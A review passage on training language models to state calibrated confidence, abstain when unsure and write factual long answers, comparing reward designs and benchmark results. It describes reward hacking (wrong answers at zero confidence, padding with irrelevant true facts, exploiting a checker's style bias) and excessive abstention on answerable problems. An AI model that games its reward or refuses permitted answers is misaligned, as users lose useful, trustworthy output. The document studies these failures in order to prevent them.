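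On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the first answer improved from 27% to 48% correct. The single-answer model is a weak comparison, since the untrained model reached 37% when asked for three programs. A list of answers is therefore useful when the reader will consider all of them, as in a differential diagnosis, but can be a poor choice when the reader will act only on the first.

### Training the confidence and leaving the answers alone

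Another way to prevent reward hacking is to keep the calibration reward from influencing the answers. The separate classifier does this because its training starts after RLVR has finished, but the developer has to train and run two large models. A linear probe, which predicts correctness from the RLVR model's final internal layer, needs far less compute, but its AUROC on HotpotQA was only 0.55.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) trains a single model to state its confidence in its own answers. The paper describes the task as a betting game in which higher confidence is a larger bet. The model first answers a question. In a separate step, it reads the question and its answer and writes a confidence from 0 to 10. The reward is the log score, and the training update applies only to the confidence, not the answer.

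The log score penalizes extreme overconfidence much more heavily than the Brier score does. For a wrong answer, the log penalty is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, while the Brier penalties are 0.81 and 0.98. At 100% the log penalty would be infinite, so the researchers clip the confidence to stay slightly above 0 and below 1.

Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding calibration alone can teach a model to give wrong answers with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues saw accuracy fall to almost zero when they trained answers and confidence together on the log score. A model can't lower its accuracy this way if its answers are held fixed. On the TriviaQA question set, Llama 3 8B kept an accuracy of 63% while its ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86.

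The AUROC is higher than RLCR's 0.69 on HotpotQA, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. A model may be better at detecting whether it has memorised a fact than at judging an inference from incomplete text. On the same TriviaQA questions, a trained probe had an equally low ECE of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.82. Some other models were less well calibrated after the same training. Qwen 2.5 3B's ECE, for example, fell from 0.53 to 0.15.

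Reinforcement learning isn't strictly necessary for training confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use ordinary supervised fine-tuning. After the model has answered, they read the probability wᵢ that it assigns to each possible confidence i from 0 to 100, then minimise

loss = Σ wᵢ (a − i/100)²

If the answer is wrong, the number 90 adds its probability times 0.81 to the loss, and the number 10 adds its probability times 0.01, so the update moves probability from high numbers to low ones. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being correct.

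Reinforcement learning would sample one confidence at a time and learn from its score, whereas this loss uses all 101 possible confidences at once. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) derives how the two approaches relate for a model that chooses among listed options. If the model samples an option and its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave that option, the average update is exactly half the update from minimising the Brier score directly. So when the correct label is known, sampling adds noise but doesn't change the average direction of the update.

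This equivalence doesn't extend to models that reason in text before stating their confidence. The model samples its reasoning, and the direct loss doesn't measure whether other reasoning would have led to a better estimate. In RLCR's test with and without the analysis, including it lowered ECE by about 0.06, a modest gain for the extra computation.

ConfTuner's results depend heavily on the starting model. After training on HotpotQA, ECE on that dataset fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. So even fine-tuning with a proper scoring rule may leave a model's stated confidence far from optimal.

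*EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) trains a model in reasoning and confidence together, also by supervised fine-tuning. The model attempts each mathematics problem several times. The researchers then fine-tune it jointly on its correct solutions and on a second task, which uses all its attempts, right and wrong. In this task, the model reads an attempt and answers "yes" or "no" to whether it is correct. The researchers repeat the process three times. They take the probability of "yes" as the model's confidence. Standard fine-tuning on yes-or-no labels minimises the log score of that probability, so this task also applies a proper scoring rule to fixed answers.

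The usual comparison is STaR, which fine-tunes only on correct solutions, so the model never trains on its failures. With Qwen-3-8B, EpiCaR and STaR reached almost the same accuracy, just under 50%, but EpiCaR's AUROC was 0.80 against 0.71, and its ECE was 0.13 against 0.18. Better confidence also reduced computation in the more capable models, where a confidence-weighted vote over 10 EpiCaR attempts matched a simple majority vote over 30 STaR attempts.

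Small models benefited less from EpiCaR. In Qwen-3-1.7B, it improved discrimination but raised ECE from 0.10 to 0.30, although rescaling the scores afterwards lowered ECE to 0.08. In Llama-3-3B, ECE fell to 0.11, compared with 0.38 under STaR, but the model solved only 8.6% of the problems. Stating 8.6% confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.08, which is better than EpiCaR's 0.10.

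### Whether calibration costs accuracy

RLCR reduced accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA and by almost nothing in mathematics. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. They argue that it comes from a conflict between training for accuracy and training for calibration.

Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts and states 95% confidence when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. It is overconfident, because its average confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 50%. Training can reduce its average confidence by making the 95% responses rarer, which also lowers its accuracy because those responses are the correct ones. Ma and colleagues prove that when an overconfident model is more confident in its correct responses than in its incorrect ones, the update that reduces confidence works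 against the update that increases accuracy.

Their result doesn't contradict RLCR's theorem, which concerns where training should end up rather than how it gets there. The conflict also depends on treating confidence as part of the whole response, when the model could keep its answers and state lower confidence scores after them. The proof in the main argument omits that higher accuracy narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy.

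Ma and colleagues' solution, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. Like Rewarding Doubt, DCPO removes any benefit from writing wrong answers, but it trains reasoning and confidence in the same run.

DCPO also changes the target for confidence. The share of correct answers in a GRPO group is a much steadier estimate of p than a single right or wrong result, but it describes the question and not the particular answer. If five of eight responses say Canberra and three say Sydney, the group accuracy is 62.5% for all eight, including the three wrong ones. Ma and colleagues therefore combine group accuracy with the result of the individual answer.

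They penalize stated confidence by its absolute distance from this target, which Tan and colleagues point out is not a proper scoring rule. If the target were a single outcome with a true probability of 70%, the expected distance would be 0.42 for a stated confidence of 70% and 0.30 for 100%, so the model would earn a higher reward by claiming certainty. Using the group average as the target reduces this problem because the average is usually close to the true probability.

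Across five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO matched the accuracy of GRPO with a plain correctness reward and beat RLCR by 4.3%. Training with DCPO reduced the model's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128. The comparison with RLCR relies on Ma and colleagues' own training runs, but RLCR's formula could explain lower accuracy on hard problems. At a given confidence q, the reward for a correct answer is only 2q higher than for a wrong one. If the model states 10%, the difference is 0.2, whereas under RLVR it is always 1. RLCR therefore gives weaker reinforcement to the rare correct answers from which a model could learn to solve harder problems.

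### Overconfidence from the training algorithm

GRPO can scale that small difference back up, because it divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. But *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this division can cause severe overconfidence, even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. The paper studied predictions of chance outcomes, such as the result of a biological experiment, where every prediction in a group is scored against the same observed result.

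If an outcome has a true probability of 70%, and half the predictions in a group are 70% and half are 80%, the 80% predictions get a slightly better log score when the outcome occurs (−0.22 against −0.36) and a much worse one when it doesn't (−1.61 against −1.20). Without the division, the large losses outweigh the more frequent small gains, so the 80% predictions have an average advantage of −0.014 and training correctly favours 70%.

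Dividing by the standard deviation turns both gaps into advantages of +1 and −1. The 80% predictions get +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in the other 30%, an average of +0.4, so training favours 80%, which is the wrong number. By the same arithmetic, training then favours 90% over 80%, and so on up to the highest number allowed. The Brier score would not help in this example, because the division would still turn every gap into +1 and −1.

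Bereket and Leskovec first showed the effect in a simple simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability. GRPO drove predictions to 99% in categories where the true probability was above one half, and to 1% where it was below. Its expected calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.002 when they removed the division by the standard deviation.

They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disturbing a given gene would have a strong effect on cells, using results from a large CRISPR experiment. On genes held out from training, ECE was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without the division. Accuracy was 67% and 68%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. PPO and RLOO, two other reinforcement learning algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, were also well calibrated. The remedy is therefore a small change to the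 formula for the advantage:

advantage = r − group mean

Another cause of the overconfidence that ordinary RLVR produces is that a correctness reward doesn't score confidence. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a correctness reward, its average confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Removing the division would not make that reward penalize false certainty.

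Rewards like RLCR's fall between these cases. Responses in the same group can give different answers, so some may be right while others are wrong. But when they all give the same answer, they share one outcome, as in the gene experiment, and the division can distort their confidence in the same way. Tan and colleagues trained without the division, which should have exposed any weakness in RLCR's signal on hard problems. With Qwen 2.5 3B, however, accuracy under the RLCR reward stayed within about two points of accuracy under the correctness-only reward on every dataset and at every level of difficulty.

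## Rewarding abstention

When a model states its confidence, the reader has to notice the "20%" beside an answer and decide whether to rely on it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that some users disregard such warnings. For those users, it may be better for the model to withhold the answer. To train a model to do this, a designer has to reward "I don't know" more than a wrong answer and less than a correct one. The sizes of these two gaps determine how sure the model should be before it answers.

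### The threshold rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If the model's best answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is above t, so the model should answer when it is more than t confident and abstain otherwise. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. A model that is 60% confident would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, which is worse than the 0 it would get by abstaining. A model that is 90% confident would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. At t = 0 there is no penalty, so grading is ordinary right-or-wrong, and a wrong guess scores the same as abstaining.

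The same rule follows if a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns t. With t = 0.75, a model that is 60% sure earns an average of 0.6 by answering and 0.75 by abstaining. The two versions are equivalent for GRPO because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards for a question.

The right value of t depends on how harmful an error would be. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym, which does little harm, with a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, leaves t open. It ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, and any t between 0 and 1 fits that ranking. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which amounts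 to a threshold of 50% for every question, whatever the subject.

### Averaging over all thresholds

A designer who doesn't know the right threshold can reward the model at all of them. The model states a confidence q with its answer. A simple rule then shows the answer at every threshold below q and replaces it with "I don't know" at every threshold above q. The reward is the total over all thresholds, with a weight w(t) on each:

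reward if correct = ∫ w(t) dt

reward if wrong = −∫ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

Both integrals run from 0 to q, the range in which the rule shows the answer.

This is a proper scoring rule for any positive weighting that keeps the integrals finite. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct. If the model states 80%, the rule shows the answer at thresholds between 60% and 80%, where answering loses points on average. If the model states 40%, the rule hides the answer at thresholds between 40% and 60%, where answering would have gained points on average. Only a stated confidence of 60% gives the best decision at every threshold.

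With the weight 2(1 − t), the reward is 2q − q², or 1 − (1 − q)², for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, exactly as in RLCR. The weight offsets the growth of the penalty, which rises from 1 at a threshold of 50% to 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive the same reward by rescaling the scores at each threshold and then weighting all thresholds equally. After rescaling, a correct answer always earns 1, a wrong one −1, and abstaining 2t − 1.

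Equal weights without the rescaling give the Brier-log hybrid from the previous section, which punishes overconfidence heavily because the very large penalties near 100% are not scaled down. Tan and colleagues prove that every such weighting passes their test against confidence reward hacking. They also prove that every reward that passes the test is such a weighting plus two constants, one for correct answers and one, no larger, for wrong answers. Rewarding abstention and rewarding confidence are therefore the same scheme, except that a model that abstains applies the threshold itself before answering, while a stated confidence lets someone else apply it afterwards.

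### A reward with three values

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single threshold. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The penalty of 1 corresponds to t = 0.5.

They compare this with a two-valued reward that gives −1 to everything except a correct answer. Suppose GRPO samples two responses to a question, one an abstention and the other a hallucination. The two-valued reward gives both −1, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the difference between them. The three-valued reward gives the abstention 0 and the hallucination −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the hallucination has an advantage of −1.

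The benefit extends to groups that contain a correct answer. In an earlier example with one lucky guess, four wrong guesses and three abstentions, right-or-wrong grading gave the abstentions and the wrong guesses the same advantage of −0.38. With the three-valued reward, the advantages are +1.98 for the lucky guess, +0.54 for each abstention and −0.90 for each wrong guess. The update encourages abstention when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in a group and discourages it when the reverse is true, which is the 50% threshold applied to a sample.

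Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with up to 50 retrieved web pages each. Another language model judged the answers. These are the results on CRAG for Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

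The paper's main measure, truthfulness, is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Reinforcement learning with the three-valued reward raised it from 5.3 points to 37.2. The two-valued reward raised it to 20.8, about half as large a gain. Adding the third value lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 20 points.

Other results were less favourable. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps of reasoning, the TruthRL model got 15.0% right and 15.9% wrong, so declining every question would have scored slightly higher. Without the retrieved pages, training lowered average accuracy over four question sets from 32.1% to 31.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 22.7% to 18.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, although it reduced errors by far more in both. The larger Llama 3.3 70B had less to gain, and TruthRL cut its average errors from 28.6% to 21.0% while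 leaving its accuracy at about 51%.

### Abstaining too often

Wei and colleagues also trained models with a different reward for abstaining, keeping 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. An abstention reward of b makes answering worthwhile when 2p − 1 is above b, so each value implies a threshold:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
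| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The paper concludes that a positive reward for abstaining encourages excessive abstention, since truthfulness is highest with a reward of zero. But the truthfulness score subtracts only 1 point for an error, so it measures all three models at a confidence threshold of 50%. If an error subtracts 3 points, as it should at a threshold of 75%, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 3.1 points per 100 questions and the one trained with zero scores −1.6. The model trained with 0.5 abstains on 9.7% more of the questions and answers 6.1% fewer of them correctly, so roughly 63% of the extra abstentions replaced correct answers. A model with a 75% threshold should withhold answers that have a 50% to 75% chance of being right, so this behaviour looks appropriate to the reward, although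 the estimate is rough because it compares separate training runs.

Over-abstention means withholding answers that would clear the threshold. Training labels can cause it. Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with several methods, including R-Tuning, for which they sampled 256 responses to each training question, relabelled the question "I don't know" if all 256 were wrong, and fine-tuned the model on the new labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, though it had solved 83.0% before training. The TruthRL model declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%. TruthRL uses GRPO, which samples fresh responses throughout training, so its signal for abstention changes as the model improves, whereas R-Tuning's labels stay fixed.

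A poor checker can have the same effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced the model that judged answers during training with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on almost all the CRAG questions. It answered 3.6% of them incorrectly and almost none correctly. This is probably because a rule rejects correct answers with unexpected wording. If the checker accepts only half of the correct answers, a model that is right 80% of the time is rewarded only 40% of the time, so it should abstain under a 50% threshold. The model then has difficulty recovering, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, and a group of only abstentions has none.

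### Letting the user set the threshold

Different users need different thresholds, and training a separate model for each would be impractical. Wu and colleagues wanted one model that adapts, a property they call behavioural calibration. For any threshold t, at least a fraction t of the answers the model gives should be correct, and it should have been able to correctly answer less than a fraction t of the questions it declines. The second condition guards against declining too often.

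Their most direct attempt used the threshold rule unchanged. For each mathematics problem, they drew t at random, stated it and the matching penalty in the prompt, and rewarded the model accordingly. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, didn't learn to use the stated threshold, and its abstention rate hardly varied with it. The model declined problems even at t = 0, where abstaining can never help, and still gave wrong answers at t = 1.

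They then trained the model to state its confidence, using the averaged reward that equals RLCR's, and had a rule outside the model apply the threshold. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, this model solved 39.5%, compared with 36.1% for a model trained on correctness alone. Its AUROC was 0.90 against 0.79, and its calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, was 0.18 against 0.56. So the model could adapt to any threshold without losing accuracy, as long as the outside rule applied it.

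The paper's main claim, that this small model handles uncertainty better than much larger ones, rests on a measure called SNR gain. It compares the ratio of correct to wrong answers across all confidence thresholds with the same ratio when the model answers everything. An answer with 80% confidence is kept at 80% of the thresholds, so the measure reduces to the logarithm of a simpler ratio, average confidence in correct answers divided by average confidence in wrong ones. That ratio was about 2.2 for the trained model, 1.7 for o4-mini and 1.2 for GPT-5, which is the comparison the abstract highlights. GPT-5 also solved 68% of the problems and had a slightly lower calibration error (0.16) than the small model. The small model was better at ranking its answers by confidence, but it was tested on the kind of problem it had trained on, and the other models had only been prompted to state their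 confidence.

PPO, the algorithm used in most of these runs, produced an even better estimate as a by-product of training. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward a response will receive. With a right-or-wrong reward, the critic's prediction estimates the probability that the response is correct. The critic's calibration error on BeyondAIME was 0.06, the lowest in the comparison. GRPO has no critic, so it doesn't provide this estimate.

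Wu and colleagues also tried withholding parts of an answer. The model writes a confidence for each step of its solution, and an interface can highlight the steps below the user's threshold. Training checks only the final answer, so the method combines the step confidences into one number. Multiplying them lets the model stay overconfident at every step, because ten steps at 80% give a product of 11%. If the method uses the lowest confidence instead, the model can express 11% overall only by giving 11% to at least one step, ideally the doubtful one. With GPT-5 judging which steps were correct, the AUROC for steps was 0.62 before training, 0.74 after training with the product, and 0.79 with the lowest confidence.

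### Stating the penalty in the question

Larger models respond to a stated threshold without special training, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues tested this with an "open rubric", meaning that each question includes its scoring rule. In February 2026 they gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompts offered credit of 0, 50%, 75% or 90% for abstaining, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for an error. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose.

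At a penalty of 1, stating the rule helped every model. GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below the zero they would have received for declining every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. All four models therefore acted overconfidently, whatever confidence they might have stated.

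The experiment mainly tested whether a scoring rule would encourage developers to adopt a fix for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it finds the two answers inconsistent. Without a stated rule, the fix reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models, from a 3-point drop for Claude Opus 4.5 to a 13-point drop for Grok 4, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would have rejected it. When the rule was stated, the fix raised every model's score at every penalty.

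Abstaining has no benefit when the penalty is zero, so Kalai and colleagues instead had the model pick the better of its two answers. The gain of one or two points therefore shows only that a second attempt helps a little, and is not evidence about abstention. They also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model that behaves well under an open rubric may still guess when nobody mentions a penalty.

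### What a hallucination rate is a share of

"Hallucination rate" has several meanings, which makes it harder to compare models on abstention. Wei and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions. Another option is to divide by the number of questions the model attempted. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, divides by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. This last rate measures how often a model that lacks the answer gives a wrong one instead of declining.

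The table applies all three definitions to SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues, whose prompts included no scoring rule. The figures for the first four models are approximate because they were back-calculated from the published scores.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% | 86% |
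| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% | 48% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 77% | 3% | 79% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 21% | 63% | 57% | 25% |

Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest error rate among the questions it attempted. Among the questions it didn't answer correctly, including those it declined, its error rate is 97%, tied with o4-mini for the highest. This is because it answers the most questions correctly and almost never declines. GPT-5-mini shows the opposite pattern. A user who checks nothing would get more correct answers from Gemini 3 Pro, and a higher proportion of correct ones. AA-Omniscience uses the second rate, which measures willingness to abstain and should be read alongside accuracy. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may have a different mix of correct answers, errors and abstentions.

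OpenAI used GPT-5-mini (which it called gpt-5-thinking-mini) and o4-mini to illustrate the downside of guessing. In this later run, GPT-5-mini abstained even more than in OpenAI's figures, and o4-mini again had the higher accuracy. That lead came from guessing, and it disappeared when the prompt stated that only correct answers would earn credit and that the model should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini then attempted 98.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

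The same comparison also tests for over-abstention. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini attempted another 62% of the questions, but its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points, so it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously declined. It was right on 43% of the questions it had chosen to answer. By Wu and colleagues' two conditions, that behaviour suits any threshold between 9% and 43%. GPT-5-mini therefore declines many questions, but still too few for a user who wants answers only when they are more likely right than wrong.

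## Rewarding factual accuracy in long answers

A model can answer or decline a question about someone's birthday, but a biography may contain thirty claims, some that the model knows and some that it is inventing. A single right-or-wrong grade is too crude for such an answer, so factuality researchers usually check each claim and base the reward on the results.

### Turning a paragraph into a reward

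Most of this work relies on a procedure that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 as FActScore. A language model splits the answer into short claims that a checker can verify separately. From "Copernicus, who was born in Toruń in 1473, studied in Kraków", it would extract a birthplace, a year of birth and a place of study. The checker retrieves documents for each claim, and a language model uses them to mark the claim as supported or unsupported. If the answer contains T claims and the sources support F of them, its factual precision is F/T. FActScore takes its documents from Wikipedia. VeriScore, a 2024 successor, uses Google Search and skips statements that no source could verify, such as opinions.

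A model can get a high precision score without being useful. Suppose it gives three answers to "Who was Copernicus?":

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safe sentences: he was an astronomer, and he argued that the Earth orbits the Sun | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| A full biography | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| The two safe sentences, then forty true facts about the planets | 42 | 42 | 100% |

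If the reward is precision alone, the two safe sentences score higher than the biography, which contains eight times as many true claims. The padded answer gets the highest score when the reward is the number of supported claims, even though it contains only two facts about Copernicus. A designer could fix both problems by measuring recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes, but that requires a complete list of the facts that belong in a good answer, which nobody has for most questions.

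### From preference pairs to online training

Tian and colleagues (2023), in FactTune, and Lin and colleagues (2024), in FLAME, used factuality scores to pair more factual answers with less factual ones. They then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely, without a separate reward model. In this offline training, researchers collect and score the answers beforehand, so a slow checker is not a problem, but the pairs go out of date as the model changes. Removing false statements also makes an answer shorter, so the preferred answers tend to be shorter, and DPO can teach the model to be brief rather than accurate.

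In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by pairing only answers of similar length. On six sets of questions, fine-tuning followed by DPO raised the average precision of Llama 3.1 8B from 45.0% to 67.8%. But GPT-4o rated the new answers better than the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

Their main method, which they first published in August 2025, is online. The model writes new answers throughout training, and the checker scores them as they arrive. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, so they ran its searches and model calls in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds. The reward is

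reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × preferred

where "preferred" is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. The three terms stand for precision, detail and relevance, and the designer sets the weights λ and μ. The training algorithm was GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. These are the averages over the six question sets:

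| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
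| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper's main result, a gain of 23.1 points in precision with 23% more supported claims, comes from a reward for precision and relevance that gives no weight to detail. Even the precision-only reward increased the number of supported claims.

The "+ 1" in the first term may explain this. It prevents division by zero, but it also penalises short answers, so two supported claims out of two score 0.67 and twenty out of twenty score 0.95. Adding a claim that has probability p of being supported raises the term's expected value whenever p is above the answer's current score, F/(T + 1). The model therefore faces a confidence threshold for each claim, as it does when deciding whether to abstain, but this threshold rises with the answer's score.

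The same arithmetic explains the padding, because a general statement that is almost certain to be true clears any threshold, whether or not it is relevant. When the researchers rewarded precision and detail together, the model had the highest precision in the table but the lowest win rate, and they found that it had added correct but less relevant statements. In an early experiment, they asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, offered to say more about immigration law, and then listed many correct facts about that subject.

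The relevance term limits such padding but doesn't rule it out. With a weight of 0.1, it adds as much to the reward as ten percentage points of precision. If the judge prefers only the full biography of Copernicus, the biography gets a reward of 16/21 + 0.1, or 0.86, while the answer padded with facts about planets gets 42/43, or 0.98. The measured win rate of 54.4% suggests that the bonus was large enough to prevent such padding in most real answers.

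### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward with no partial credit, called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). The reward is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The checker reads the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims, which makes it two to four times as fast as VeriScore in the paper's setup.

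An answer with an invented detail can still earn full reward if none of the retrieved documents mention the subject, although the paper describes this as rewarding only answers that are entirely correct. The weaker test does limit the harm from useless documents. If a search returns nothing relevant, every answer in the GRPO group earns 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing false from the question.

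They trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on biographies and on other questions about people, places and things. The share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% when they used VeriScore precision as the reward. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6 and had about three quarters fewer false claims, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

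Binary RAR also did less harm to other skills than the VeriScore reward did. On AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge the helpfulness of replies, the score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with Binary RAR and to 42.2 with the VeriScore reward. The average over ten tests, including mathematics and code, rose from 61.6 before training to 62.2 with Binary RAR. The researchers stopped training if any of these scores fell by more than 10%, so early stopping may partly explain these results.

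The all-or-nothing rule also encourages the model to say little. Suppose an answer has ten claims that are each 98% likely to pass the check and two that are each 60% likely, all independent. The answer earns the reward 29% of the time, or 82% without the two doubtful claims, so the model learns to drop them. But dropping each of the remaining claims also raises the chance of reward slightly, until nothing is left. Only the penalty for drifting from the original model counteracts this incentive. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers.

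Softer versions of the reward worked less well. When the reward was the share of claims without a contradiction, the model added true but less relevant statements. When the same checker rated factuality from 0 to 10, the model exploited the checker's bias toward certain styles. A reward for general quality raised the share of incorrect claims to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the quality judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

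### Rewarding what the model already knows

Searching during training is slow and expensive, so in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) do all the searching beforehand. They sample eight answers to each question from the model before training it, extract the claims and check them against a copy of Wikipedia. They filter the supported claims into a checklist for that question. They also train a small model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

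During reinforcement learning, the policy earns reward for covering the checklist, for not contradicting it, and for making claims that the small model scores as true. The checklist provides a usable form of recall, because it lists facts the model has shown it can produce. Varying the weights on Qwen2.5-14B gave these results, where LongWiki and Factory are two sets of questions and recall compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32:

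| Reward for facts | FActScore | Recall, LongWiki | Precision, Factory | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8% | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.68 | 0.27 | 81.5% |
| Checklist and truthfulness, equal weight | 61.2% | 0.68 | 0.35 | 65.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.37 | 0.49 | 15.3% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone gave the most accurate answers, but it cut recall almost in half, and the judge rarely preferred them. A win rate from such a judge can show that answers have not become useless, but it is poor evidence that they are true. The checklist-only model won 81.5% of the comparisons on Factory, even though its answers there were less precise than before training.

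The combined reward improved both precision and recall, but the comparison was with a weak baseline, a model that had only been pretrained and was answering from a few examples in its prompt. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model already had a FActScore of 61.1%, and the same method raised that only to 65.0%. The method increased detail far more, raising recall on another question set, LongFact, from 0.41 to 0.69.

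After a one-time preparation of 20 hours, scoring with this method took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds with FActScore. The model can't learn new facts this way, which Li, Wang and colleagues intend because they want it to express what it already knows. They acknowledge that the method could reinforce the original model's mistakes.

### Marking doubtful steps before answering

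Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, leave the model's reasoning unrestricted and limit only what it includes in the answer. Their method, calibration-aware generation, uses supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward. The model first writes its reasoning and answer. VeriScore then checks the claims in each reasoning step, and the researchers label the step reliable or unreliable according to the share of claims that the sources support. GPT-5 rewrites the answer to remove or soften whatever depends on unreliable steps. The model then trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer, so it learns to write both the labels and the more cautious answer itself. Smaller models get a further round of training in which a larger model guides their word choices.

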